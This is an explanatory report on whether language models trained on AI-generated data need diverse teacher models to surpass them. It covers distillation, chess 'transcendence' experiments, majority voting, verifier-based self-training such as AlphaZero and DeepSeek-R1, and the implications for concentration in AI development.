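# Whether training AI on AI-generated data requires diverse models, and what that means for concentration in AI development

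## The question and the argument behind it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting text. At first, people had written nearly all of that text, but developers now also train new models on the output of existing ones. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, call such material "a central ingredient" of training, partly because human writing may become a bottleneck. But a model that learns by imitating another would seem to end up, at best, about as good as the one it imitates.

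Jack Clark asked in *Import AI 378* (July 2024) what it might take to get past that ceiling. *Transcendence* by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), which he had just described, was a chess paper in which a model learned from the games of modest players and could sometimes outplay all of them, if the games were diverse enough. Clark applied this condition to AI systems, asking, "does this mean AI-driven superintelligence requires a diverse set of AI models?" If so, he wrote, it may be an advantage to have models "made by different groups of people", because separate groups would create more diversity.

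Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, which has since named him its Head of Public Benefit. He writes the newsletter alongside that job, and it has more than 100,000 readers a week, according to *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a short biography from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. He therefore works at one of the few companies his question concerns. He did not assert an answer. The passage is three sentences long, labelled "Things that make you go 'hmmmm'", and hedged with "might", "if so" and "may be".

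The answer matters for concentration, the degree to which one or a few developers do the most advanced AI development. Training the most advanced models is expensive, which favours large companies. But if progress depended on learning from many different models, a lone developer might, for technical reasons, achieve less than several could.

### Teachers, students and synthetic data

*Synthetic data* is training data that an AI model produced, rather than data from people or measurement. The model that produces it is the *teacher*, and the model that learns from it is the *student*. Developers make synthetic data in several ways, and the differences matter later in this report.

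The simplest method is to train a model on a teacher model's answers. Researchers at Tencent, whose work Clark covered in the same issue, had OpenAI's GPT-4 write 1.09 million maths problems and GPT-4o solve them. They then trained a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family on the problems and solutions.

A teacher can also rewrite existing text. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a project to build better open language models for Portuguese, used a small Qwen model to turn low-quality web pages into structured summaries. Much of the content here comes from the page, and the teacher mostly supplies the form.

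A developer can also let the teacher try repeatedly and keep only the attempts that pass a check. In *Closing the Data Loop* (2026), a teacher wrote five solutions to each problem, and a second model compared each solution with a known reference answer. Only solutions that agreed with the reference went into the training set, which held about 460,000 problem–solution pairs. The second model acted as a *verifier*, which is anything that can check an answer without having produced it, such as a proof checker, a suite of software tests or the rules of a game. The filter adds information about which attempts were right, which the teacher's raw output lacks. Teacher and student can even be the same model. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) samples several answers per question from a Qwen3 model and trains that model on the ones that pass verification.

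*Distillation* means training a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs or output probabilities. The name comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who cared about the probabilities. A model that labels images gives some probability to every label it knows, including the wrong ones. Shown a BMW, it may give "garbage truck" a very small probability, yet one many times larger than the probability it gives "carrot". Those ratios carry information about how the teacher generalises, which a bare label would throw away. To make the small probabilities count for more, Hinton and colleagues raised a setting called the temperature, $T$, in the formula that turns a network's raw scores $z_i$ into probabilities $q_i$:

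$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is usually 1. A higher $T$ makes the probabilities more even, and a lower one concentrates them on the most likely option. Low temperatures also matter when a finished model produces its answers. With *low-temperature sampling*, a model gives its most probable output nearly every time. Zhang and colleagues connected this to majority voting, because if the model learned from many sources, low-temperature sampling acts like a majority vote among them.

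People now also use "distillation" to mean training on a teacher's text, and van Duijn and colleagues explain how the two uses relate. A student with access to the teacher's probabilities can match the whole distribution over possible next words. A proprietary model behind a paid interface usually returns only text, so at each step the student can train only on the one word (strictly, the one token, a word or piece of a word) that the teacher produced. Distillation is then ordinary training on another model's text. A developer can see all the probabilities of its own models, but it can seldom see a rival's unless the rival has released an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anyone can download and run.

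### What "diversity" can mean

Clark's three sentences apply the idea of diversity to chess games, chess players, AI models and groups of people. For AI teachers, it helps to distinguish three things, because they have very different implications for how many developers are needed.

A single model can produce varied outputs. The Tencent researchers had a model infer who might plausibly read or write various web texts, which gave them about a billion invented personas. They then prompted for maths problems using a different persona each time. Anyone with access to one capable model can do something similar.

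One developer can also make several different models. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition models with the same design and training procedure, varying only the random starting values. They then trained one student model on the ten models' averaged predictions. The three teacher models in *Tucano 2 Cool* are also closely related, as they are different sizes of Qwen2.5. A developer that wanted more variety could change the data or the architecture, but this would cost more.

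*MatVerse* (2026), a materials science model, learned partly from worked solutions by four teacher models. Three were Qwen models and the fourth was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, so the mixture had some variety both within one developer and across developers.

Diverse training data can come from one model, from several models made by one company, or from models made by different companies. Only the last requires more than one developer. An experiment in which diverse data improves a student model is therefore relevant to concentration only if one company's models could not have supplied the useful diversity. The kind of diversity also matters. Giving the teacher model a new persona, for example, may change the topic and wording of a maths problem without changing the mistakes the teacher makes in solving it.

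### What "superhuman" can mean

Zhang and colleagues gave a precise definition of *transcendence*, or surpassing the sources. Let $f_1, \dots, f_k$ be the sources, $\hat f$ the student, and $R$ the average score on some set of test tasks. The student surpasses its sources when

$$R(\hat f) > \max_{i} R(f_i)$$

that is, when it scores higher than the best single source. This is a lower bar than it sounds. The comparison is with each source on its own and not with all of them pooled, so a student can clear it by answering as the majority of its sources would have answered. It need not produce a single answer that none of them gave.

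Outperforming the best people is different from outperforming the people a model learned from, and it is closer to what "superintelligence" usually suggests. A student that beats every club player it learned from may still lose to a grandmaster. Zhang and colleagues wrote that the error-removing effect in their paper is no evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond those of a human expert.

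Clark argued that superintelligence requires transcendence, because a machine that learns from human data and ends up smarter than any human must have got more out of the data than any one contributor put in. That seems right for human data, but it doesn't always hold when the teachers are AIs. If a teacher is already better than any person at some task, a student that only equals it is superhuman without having surpassed its teacher. A student may also surpass a set of weak teachers and still be worse than a competent human. So even if a student needs varied sources to surpass them, it doesn't necessarily need that variety to reach superintelligence. It does if the available teachers are still below that level and imitation is the only way to reach it.

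### The argument in four steps

Clark did not explain how the argument moves from chess games to groups of people making AI models. The version below is this report's reconstruction and should not be attributed to Clark.

1. An imitator surpasses its sources only if they err differently.
2. This holds when the sources are AI models.
3. Separate developers' models differ more than one developer can make its own models differ.
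4. Developers can train on each other's outputs.

Hence many developers have an advantage over one.

A calculation shows why step 1 is plausible. Suppose three sources each answer 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 78% of the time ($0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$), and a student that learns to answer with the majority beats all three. If they all get the same 30% of questions wrong, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and the student learns their shared mistakes. Mistakes that several models tend to make on the same questions are called *correlated errors*, and they are the main threat to any scheme for learning from a crowd. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) state something close to step 1, although the variety they describe includes differences in expertise as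 well as in errors.

Step 1 applies only to students that learn purely by imitation, not to those that also get feedback from a verifier. It also doesn't require the errors to come from separate models. If a single source makes random errors, sampling it many times could average them out, but it would not remove a mistake that the source makes every time.

In step 2, the arithmetic of voting is the same whether people or models cast the votes, but the models' errors may not differ enough. Chess players learn the game separately and pick up their own bad habits, whereas language models may have been trained on much of the same internet text and, increasingly, on each other's output. Training on AI output also risks *model collapse*, a loss of quality or variety when models are trained repeatedly on AI-generated text.

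Step 3 introduces the number of developers and is probably the weakest step in the argument. It compares how much models from different developers differ with how much one developer *could* make its own models differ if it tried, which is harder to measure than how much they differ today. The argument also works only if the extra difference raises the student's score. If a single company could get nearly all the benefit from variety among its own models, step 3 might be true and the conclusion would still hardly matter.

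Step 4 is mostly about access, not learning theory. Other developers' models can help train a student model only if the student's developer can get their outputs, which requires both technical access and permission under contracts and the law. A change in either could make step 4 true or false without any change in the models.

Even if all four steps hold, they support only the conclusion that having a diverse set of models is an advantage. That matches the end of Clark's passage better than its beginning, where he asked whether superintelligence *requires* such a set. The advantage is also to the field as a whole. Several developers might between them get further than one could alone, but it would not follow that each of them is better off for having rivals.

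Clark's question has three main answers. The first is that students need varied sources in order to surpass them. This is consistent with all four steps but by itself establishes only the first two. The second is that one line of models (successive or sibling models from one developer, with shared data, code or starting weights) is enough wherever something can check the answers. This contradicts step 1 because it implies that the student doesn't have to rely on imitation. The third is that variety is necessary but one developer can produce it in-house, which contradicts step 3.

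## The view that varied sources are needed to surpass them

The case for varied sources starts from a proof that imitation alone cannot beat the best source. Zhang and colleagues studied an idealised version of training in which one of $k$ sources, picked at random with equal chances, supplies the answer $y$ to each question $x$. The student model sees unlimited data of this kind and learns to predict the answers as well as possible. These assumptions favour the student, so any remaining limit comes from imitation itself, not from a shortage of data or a badly designed network.

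### Why imitation stops at the average

Language models learn by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty that is larger the less probability the model gave to the answer that actually came up. With unlimited data, the lowest penalty goes to a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Because each source supplies an equal share of the answers, those frequencies are simply the average of the sources:

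$$\hat f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

If three of five sources answer "yes" to a question and two answer "no", the student answers "yes" 60% of the time, which reproduces the disagreement without settling it.

A source's score is an average over the answers it might give, weighted by how likely it is to give them. The score of a blend is therefore the blend of the scores:

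$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

This is Proposition 1 of the paper. The student matches the best source if all the sources are equally good and otherwise does worse. Variety makes no difference at this point, since five sources with completely different weaknesses still produce a student with their average ability.

### How a vote gets past the best source

Lowering the temperature towards zero changes this, because the student then always gives its most probable answer. When each source gives one definite answer, the student's probability for an answer is the share of sources that gave it, so the most probable answer is the one with the most votes. When the sources are uncertain, each splits its vote among the answers in proportion to the probabilities it gives them.

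By Proposition 2, the student beats its best source at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if the student that always gives the most probable answer beats that source. This reduces the question about training to one about voting, but it doesn't establish when the vote beats the best source.

Suppose five teachers answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

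$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.683$$

If five teachers are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a student that gives the majority answer scores 68.3%. With 101 such teachers, it would score about 98%. If the teachers all made the same errors, the student would score only 60%, regardless of how many teachers it had.

Real cases lie somewhere between these, and voting doesn't always help. Suppose each teacher has a 90% chance of getting easy questions right but only a 30% chance on questions that contain a trap, and half the questions are of each kind. Every teacher still averages 60%. The majority of five is right about 99% of the time on the easy questions, but only 16% of the time on the trap questions. Overall the vote scores 57.7%, which is worse than any one teacher, and adding more teachers pushes it down towards 50%. The teachers' errors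 are correlated even though none copied another, because the same questions tend to mislead them all.

The vote works better on questions with many possible answers. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two sources that each usually choose a wrong chess move, but not the same one. If, for illustration, each source plays the right move 40% of the time and its own wrong move 60% of the time, the right move averages 40% and the two wrong moves average 30% each. At low temperature, the student therefore always plays the right move and outperforms both sources.

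Proposition 4 extends this to sources with different competences. Each source is perfect on its own subset of the questions and guesses at random on the others. With five such specialists, ten possible answers per question and a test that covers all five subsets equally, each specialist scores $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 28\%$. On any given question, the student gives the right answer a probability of 28%, of which 20% comes from the specialist and 8% from the other sources' guesses, and gives each wrong answer 8%. A student that samples from these probabilities scores 28%, in line with Proposition 1, but at low temperature it scores 100%.

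In the most impressive case for this view, five sources that are each wrong most of the time produce a student that is never wrong. This result depends heavily on the assumption that non-specialists guess at random. If the other four sources shared one misconception, they would outvote the specialist on every question.

### The chess experiment

Chess is a good test of this theory because players have numerical ratings, which make it easy to tell whether a student has surpassed its sources. Zhang and colleagues used about a billion human games played on lichess.org between January and October 2023. They trained three models, ChessFormer 1000, 1300 and 1500, each only on games between players rated no higher than the number in its name. The average player is rated around 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model, and learned to predict the next character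 in a written record of the moves. None of them received the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

Each model then played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess engine, at each of three strength settings. The researchers had already measured the ratings of these settings at roughly 1550, 1840 and 2140. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

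At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. They surpassed their sources only at low temperatures. ChessFormer 1500 only roughly matched its best sources.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at where the improvement came from. They took the positions from 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at the low temperature and sampled 100 alternative moves in each position at the normal temperature of 1. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature raised the average chance of winning from 37.8% to just under 40%. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. The chance of winning changed little in most positions but rose by more than five percentage points in some. One would expect this pattern if low temperature mainly removes occasional blunders, so the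 experiment is good evidence that an imitator can surpass its sources by averaging out their errors.

The evidence that a model needs *diverse* sources to surpass them is much weaker. It rests on ChessFormer 1500's failure, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less diverse data. To measure diversity, they took positions that occur often in the data and calculated the normalised entropy of the moves people played there. This is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. Average entropy was highest for the games capped at 1000, lower for 1300 and lowest for 1500, as their explanation predicts.

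But the comparison covers only three datasets, and the players get better as the entropy falls, so it can't separate the effect of diversity from that of skill. The measure also leaves out most of the middlegame, because it needs positions with more than 100 recorded moves, and most positions between about move 16 and the endgame occur only once. All three models ended up near 1500, and a simpler explanation would be that a model this small, playing without sight of the board, can't get much better than that on any of these datasets.

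An earlier chess project also gives some reason to doubt the diversity explanation. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, describes nine models, each trained to predict the moves of players at one level, from 1100 to 1900. It reports that every model plays above the level of its training games, but gives no playing ratings for them. If that's right, players rated 1500 and above still differ enough for a vote among them to improve play.

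Maia also shows that a vote leaves some errors in place. Anderson and colleagues compared playing the 1100 version to playing "a committee of 1100-rated players", whose idiosyncratic mistakes tend to average out, but added that it still makes many human-like blunders. When a person makes a terrible mistake, such as leaving a queen undefended, Maia predicts that exact mistake more than 25% of the time. In one position, the models predicted that players would keep choosing a tempting but wrong pawn move until they reached a rating of about 1500. A vote among weaker players would choose that move too. Human players therefore make both shared and idiosyncratic errors, and a student can average out only the idiosyncratic ones.

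The transcendence paper also reports two smaller experiments. In one, five simulated experts sorted data into ten categories, each using a randomly distorted version of the correct rule. A student surpassed the best of them when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. This tests diversity more directly than the chess games do, though larger distortions also made the experts less accurate, and the distortions were independent by design. In the other, language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters answered reading-comprehension questions better at lower temperatures. This extends the error-removing effect to language, but it doesn't show that the models surpassed their sources, because the experiment had no scores for the people who wrote their training text.

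### Specialists, and knowledge that no source has

Proposition 1 assumes that every source is equally likely to answer every question. Real writers aren't like this, as lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do. Abreu and colleagues dropped the assumption and found a second way to surpass the sources, which they call *skill selection*. (Their name for the voting effect is *skill denoising*.)

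Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On a test split evenly between the fields, each scores 60%. If both write equally about both fields, a student that imitates them also scores 60%. But if each supplies 90% of the training text in their own field, the student scores $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 84\%$. The student surpasses both without a lower temperature, because most of the training text in each field comes from the expert in that field.

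Abreu and colleagues give a condition that any two sources $a$ and $b$ must meet for this to work:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\big(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b)\big)\big(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x)\big)\Big] > 0$$

Here $r_x(f_a)$ is $a$'s expected score on question $x$, and $g(a \mid x)$ is the probability that an answer to $x$ in the training data came from $a$. The inequality means that each source must tend to supply more of the data on the questions where it is the better of the two. It comes from adding the requirement for the student to beat $a$ to the requirement for it to beat $b$. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If $a$ is better at everything and also writes most of the text, the inequality holds, but any text from $b$ lowers the student's performance below $a$'s.

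To test these ideas with sources whose knowledge they could control, Abreu and colleagues built a fictional world of about 25,000 entities, such as people and places, and 54,500 facts connecting them. They took the structure from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and used GPT-4o-mini to invent the names, so the facts could not have been in any model's earlier training data. Each simulated expert knew some of the facts correctly and held false beliefs about the rest, with a wrong entity of the same type in place of the right one. The researchers turned each expert's beliefs into paragraphs of simple sentences. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on these paragraphs and then tested how well it completed true facts.

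In the voting experiment, each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts. The student completed over 80% correctly at temperature 0 but stayed near the experts' level at temperature 1. The student could surpass the experts because, on a typical fact, about 20 experts name the right entity and the other 80 scatter across many wrong ones, so the right entity usually gets the most votes. On yes-or-no questions, a majority of experts this inaccurate would choose the wrong answer nearly every time. The result shows how much a student can gain when experts' errors scatter, as they did here because the researchers generated them independently.

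For skill selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 topics and gave each expert a different pattern of knowledge across them, covering either 1% or 10% of all the facts. They also varied how strictly the experts kept to topics they knew. In the strictest setting, an expert who knew nothing about a topic wrote nothing about it. With enough experts, the student came close to perfect accuracy in both the 1% and 10% cases, and it did better when the experts kept more strictly to their own topics.

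The third way, *skill generalization*, is the most interesting for anyone hoping that imitation could lead beyond human knowledge, because the student has to answer questions that none of its sources can. For example, it might be asked which award a film's screenwriter won, when one expert knows who wrote the film and another knows which award that writer won. Abreu and colleagues call questions that combine two facts in this way two-hop questions. They used a larger model than before, the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, and gave each expert a single topic and no false beliefs. The training data included two-hop facts from within one expert's topic so that the student could learn the format, but all the test questions combined facts from two experts.

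The student learned the individual facts almost perfectly but had trouble combining them. With all 80,000 two-hop training examples, it answered 34% of the test questions correctly, compared with about 20% for guessing the most common entity of the right type. Rewording the paragraphs of single facts in several ways raised its accuracy to 37%, while rewording the two-hop examples made no difference. Accuracy passed 60% once the student could write down the intermediate entity, such as the screenwriter's name, before answering. Abreu and colleagues point out that this largely turns the task back into skill selection, because each step is then a fact that some expert knew.

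They also offer a theory of when a student will learn to combine facts. A model that memorises two-hop examples must store one entry for each, whereas a model that combines single facts must store only those facts, plus a fixed amount of information for combining them. If training favours the simpler solution, the student should learn to combine facts once the two-hop examples outnumber the single facts by more than that fixed amount. The experiment used 80,000 examples and about 54,500 facts, and the student still got only 34% of the new combinations right without writing out the steps. Either combining facts requires storing a lot of extra information, or training favours simplicity less than the theory assumes.

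These results broaden the case for varied sources, because sources can complement each other's knowledge as well as cancel each other's mistakes. They also show that useful variety doesn't always require several sources. A single source with all the experts' combined knowledge would have worked as well in the two-hop experiment, and the rewording that added three points came from templates and one model, GPT-4o-mini.

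### When one source is enough

Zhang and colleagues call diversity a necessary condition for practically effective voting, and Abreu and colleagues write that a model can surpass its sources only if those sources are sufficiently heterogeneous. But Proposition 3 in the paper by Zhang and colleagues describes a student that surpasses a single source.

The source in Proposition 3 gives the best answer with probability $1 - \rho$ and picks an answer at random with probability $\rho$. If $\rho$ is one half and there are ten answers, it is right 55% of the time and gives each wrong answer 5% of the time. A student that learns these probabilities and answers at low temperature is right every time. The student learns from only one source, but that source's errors are spread across the wrong answers, just as a crowd's errors are.

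The apparent contradiction comes from the word "diversity". The entropy measure in the chess experiment captures how much the *moves* vary, so a single erratic player could score high on it. Zhang and colleagues explain their results this way, suggesting that a 1000-rated player is like a noisy 1500-rated player, but a 1500-rated player is not like a noisy 2000-rated one. That explanation concerns how random each player's errors are and doesn't require the players to differ from each other. Programmable Mutter's *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*, a newsletter commentary on the paper, likewise notes that much of the diversity among mediocre players is "noise rather than intelligent play". Neither paper reports an experiment that could separate the two explanations, such as training one model on many games by a single weak player and another on the same number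 of games by many players of equal strength.

Denoising therefore requires the right answer to be the most common one in the training data, which can happen with different sources or with one source whose errors are random. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the exact threshold for votes among one model's attempts at a question with two possible answers. As the number of attempts grows, the majority settles on the right answer if each attempt is right more than half the time, and on the wrong answer if each is right less than half the time. If a model usually gets a trick question wrong, training on its majority answer will make it give the wrong answer more consistently.

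Language models seem to have a good deal of random error to remove. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sampled answers from ordinary language models in a way that strongly favours those the model gives a high overall probability. They used no further training, second model or verifier. On tests of mathematics, programming and science, the method nearly matched and sometimes beat reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) gives a theory of the same effect, called "sharpening", in which a model can contain better answers than it usually gives and its own confidence helps to find them.

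A defender of varied sources can fairly reply that a language model isn't really a single source. It learned from the text of a vast number of people, so sharpening its answers may work like a vote among them, taken after they wrote. That is plausible, but it means the variety was already inside one model, so it doesn't support using several models.

Low temperature also resembles voting less closely as answers get longer. Language models produce text one token at a time, so a low temperature favours the most probable next token, not the most probable whole answer. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) gives the example of a model that, when asked for 2 + 2, begins by planning with probability 0.4 and by guessing with probability 0.6. At a temperature of 0.25, it would begin by guessing about 84% of the time. If planning always leads to 4 and guesses scatter over several wrong numbers, a vote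 on the final answers would choose 4, but the low temperature makes 4 less likely. Karan and Du avoid this problem by weighing complete answers. The difference probably matters little for chess moves, which are only a few characters long, but it could be decisive for a long mathematical solution.

### From human players to AI teachers

Neither of the two main experiments used AI models as sources. The chess models learned from people, and a program generated the simulated experts' errors to specification. Step 2 of the argument, that the same reasoning holds when the sources are AI models, is therefore an extrapolation.

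In one respect, the extrapolation makes varied sources more important. A human chess player has no temperature setting, so training a student on that player's games may be the only way to get a cleaner version of their play. An AI teacher already has a temperature setting. In the idealised theory, a student with a single teacher learns exactly the teacher's probabilities, so at low temperature it gives the same answers the teacher would give at low temperature. Those answers are better than the teacher's ordinary samples, but a developer could get this benefit, the one in Proposition 3, by lowering the teacher's temperature instead of training a student.

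Turning down the temperature leaves the teacher's systematic errors in place. Other teachers that make different errors, or have knowledge the first one lacks, might correct them. This is the best argument for varied AI sources, and it is narrower than the claim that data should be diverse. The teachers must differ in their systematic errors, and the right answer must still outweigh the wrong ones when the student combines the teachers' outputs.

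Zhang and colleagues cite research on teams of programs that play the board game Go. Diverse teams that voted on moves beat uniform teams, even when the uniform team's members were individually stronger. So AI systems can differ in useful ways, at least in a board game. Large language models may differ less because their training data overlaps. This report later discusses measuring how often their mistakes coincide.

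Imitation has a limit however diverse the AI teachers are. Voting can only choose among answers that at least one source sometimes gives. Skill selection has the student follow whichever source can answer correctly, and skill generalization reaches answers that follow from the sources' combined facts. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework leaves out *skill discovery*, which means learning abilities that aren't present in the sources in any of these ways.

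This matters for Clark's question because a superintelligent system would presumably have to discover things, and neither paper shows that more varied sources would make an imitator do so. Zhang and colleagues mention another way a model can outperform its training data. Decision Transformer, a model that learns from records of past attempts and how well each one went, can sometimes do better than the best recorded attempt when a user asks it for a higher score. Unlike a pure imitator, it has information about which attempts succeeded, and a verifier can supply that information for a single line of models.

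## The view that one line of models is enough when answers can be checked

A verifier can identify the right answer even if that answer would get almost no votes, whereas a majority vote can only pick the most common one. A developer with a verifier may therefore not need many teacher models, because a model can learn from its own correct attempts, even if they are few.

### The loop

The model attempts each question many times, the verifier checks the attempts, and the developer trains the model on the ones that pass. The improved model then repeats the process.

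Suppose a model gets a hard question right 5% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. In 64 attempts, it will give that wrong answer about 19 times and the right answer about 3 times. Both a majority vote and low-temperature sampling would choose the wrong answer. But the chance that at least one of the 64 attempts is right is

$$1 - 0.95^{64} \approx 0.962$$

A verifier would pick out the successful attempts. In the idealised theory from the previous section, a student that imitated only those attempts would answer the question correctly every time, without help from a second model.

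Getting this one question right is of little use, since the developer already had a way to check the answer. Developers hope that training on successes also improves the model's reasoning on other questions, including harder ones. If the model gets a harder question right 0.1% of the time, 64 attempts have only a 6% chance of including a success, so the model usually has nothing to learn from. If practice on easier questions raises the success rate to 1%, that chance becomes 47%. Much of the dispute about this method depends on whether practice really has this effect, which is an empirical question.

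The 5% must also be the success rate on a single question. A model that always gets 5% of questions right and never gets the others right also averages 5%, but sampling it more would not solve any of the others, so the loop would have no rare successes to make common.

### Information and computation

A theorem called the data processing inequality seems to rule out any gain from training on a model's own output. If $Z$ is computed from $Y$ alone, then $Z$ can't contain more information about some third thing $X$ than $Y$ does:

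$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

By the data processing inequality, the text a model writes contains no more information about the world than its training data did. Several teacher models trained on different data could still each provide information the others lack, so the inequality seems to support using varied sources.

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* (2025), argues that the theorem proves much less than people think. One reason is that model output often comes with information that the model didn't have. When a person picks the best of 1,024 outputs, the choice can add as much as 10 bits of information. If a test result or laboratory measurement determines which attempts are kept, the training data no longer depend on $Y$ alone, so the inequality doesn't apply.

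The other reason is computation. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and in principle determine the best move in every position, but nobody can carry out the full calculation. Gwern considers a language model trained on games played by Stockfish. The games contain no information that wasn't already in the rules, but they give the model the results of searches it would otherwise have to do itself. The data processing inequality doesn't capture this benefit because it doesn't account for how much computation anything takes.

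Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give a formal account of this idea. They define *epiplexity* as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, and they show that computation alone can increase it. They also warn that this structure may not be useful for a particular task. Their account answers the objection in principle, but a developer can't use it to predict how much a given training loop will achieve.

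Gwern's essay argues that training a model on the best of $n$ attempts makes it more like a group of $n$ copies of itself and less prone to random errors. If the model can also consult something like the game tree, it can correct its *systematic* errors. This distinction is the most important part of the essay for Clark's question, because systematic errors were the best reason for wanting varied AI teachers.

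The essay also gives reasons to want other developers' models. They may have learned from data that nobody else has, and a group of different models used as judges will share fewer blind spots. A proof checker can't supply a fact that appears only in a rival's database. The case for one line of models is therefore much stronger when a model could work out the answer than when it would need information it doesn't have.

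### AlphaZero

The best historical evidence for this view is AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind researchers Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained without any human games. It started with the rules and a neural network with random parameters. For each board position, the network gives a probability to every move, $\mathbf{p}$, and predicts the result of the game, $v$. Before moving, the program uses these outputs to search through possible continuations, which gives it better move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules then determine the result $z$, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

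$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term moves the network's predictions towards the actual results. The second trains the network to immediately choose moves it previously found only by searching, and the third keeps the parameters small. In effect, the teacher is the network with search and the student is the same network without it, so each improvement in the student also improves the next teacher.

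AlphaZero learned chess without human examples. It overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs in the world, after four hours of training, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained program won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It also discovered for itself the 12 openings that people play most often. ChessFormer 1000, by contrast, learned from weak human players and could only average out their errors.

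This is also about as pure a case of one line of models as one could ask for. AlphaZero's predecessor generated its training games with the best version so far, but Silver and colleagues simply kept updating a single network. They did add random noise to its move choices so that it would try moves it thought unpromising. The program therefore needed varied attempts, but it didn't need varied sources. (DeepMind later trained a whole population of agents for its StarCraft program, AlphaStar, which the next section discusses.)

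But chess is an unusually favourable case. The rules determine the result of every finished game with almost no computation, and the program can play as many games as its developer can afford. AlphaZero's training method was general, but it still needed a separate network for each game. As *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

### Language models that learn from checked attempts

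In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a similar loop could greatly improve a language model's reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company created DeepSeek-R1-Zero by training its own DeepSeek-V3-Base on mathematics, programming and logic problems, without first showing it worked solutions to imitate. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. Simple rules checked the format of each attempt and whether its final answer matched the known one or its code passed test cases.

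The training method compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, it gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

and training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and attempts with negative scores less likely. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If only one of the 16 attempts is right, it gets a score of about 3.9 and each of the others gets about −0.26. If all of them are right or all are wrong, there is no difference to learn from.

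After 10,400 training steps and about 5.3 million attempts, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%, so the trained model still made random errors that voting could remove.

This is strong evidence that a model can improve a great deal by practising on problems with checkable answers, but weaker evidence that one line of models is enough. DeepSeek-AI report that they didn't deliberately train the base model on synthetic data, but that some of the web pages they collected contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that their model may have learned from those models indirectly. So although only one model took part in the reinforcement learning, it may have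 started with knowledge from more than one line.

R1-Zero also relied on people to supply the problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model set its own problems and solve them. The model writes a short Python program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or reconstruct the program from examples. The computer checks the answers by running code.

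The model also earns a reward for setting useful problems. A problem it solves in a fraction $\bar r$ of its attempts earns $1 - \bar r$, except that problems it always or never solves earn nothing. For example, a problem solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one solved seven times earns 0.125. This steers the model towards problems it can only just solve. The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say even this was unnecessary.

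They then tested the models on standard programming and mathematics benchmarks, none of which they had used for training:

| Base model | Average before | Average after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Coder | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B Coder | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |

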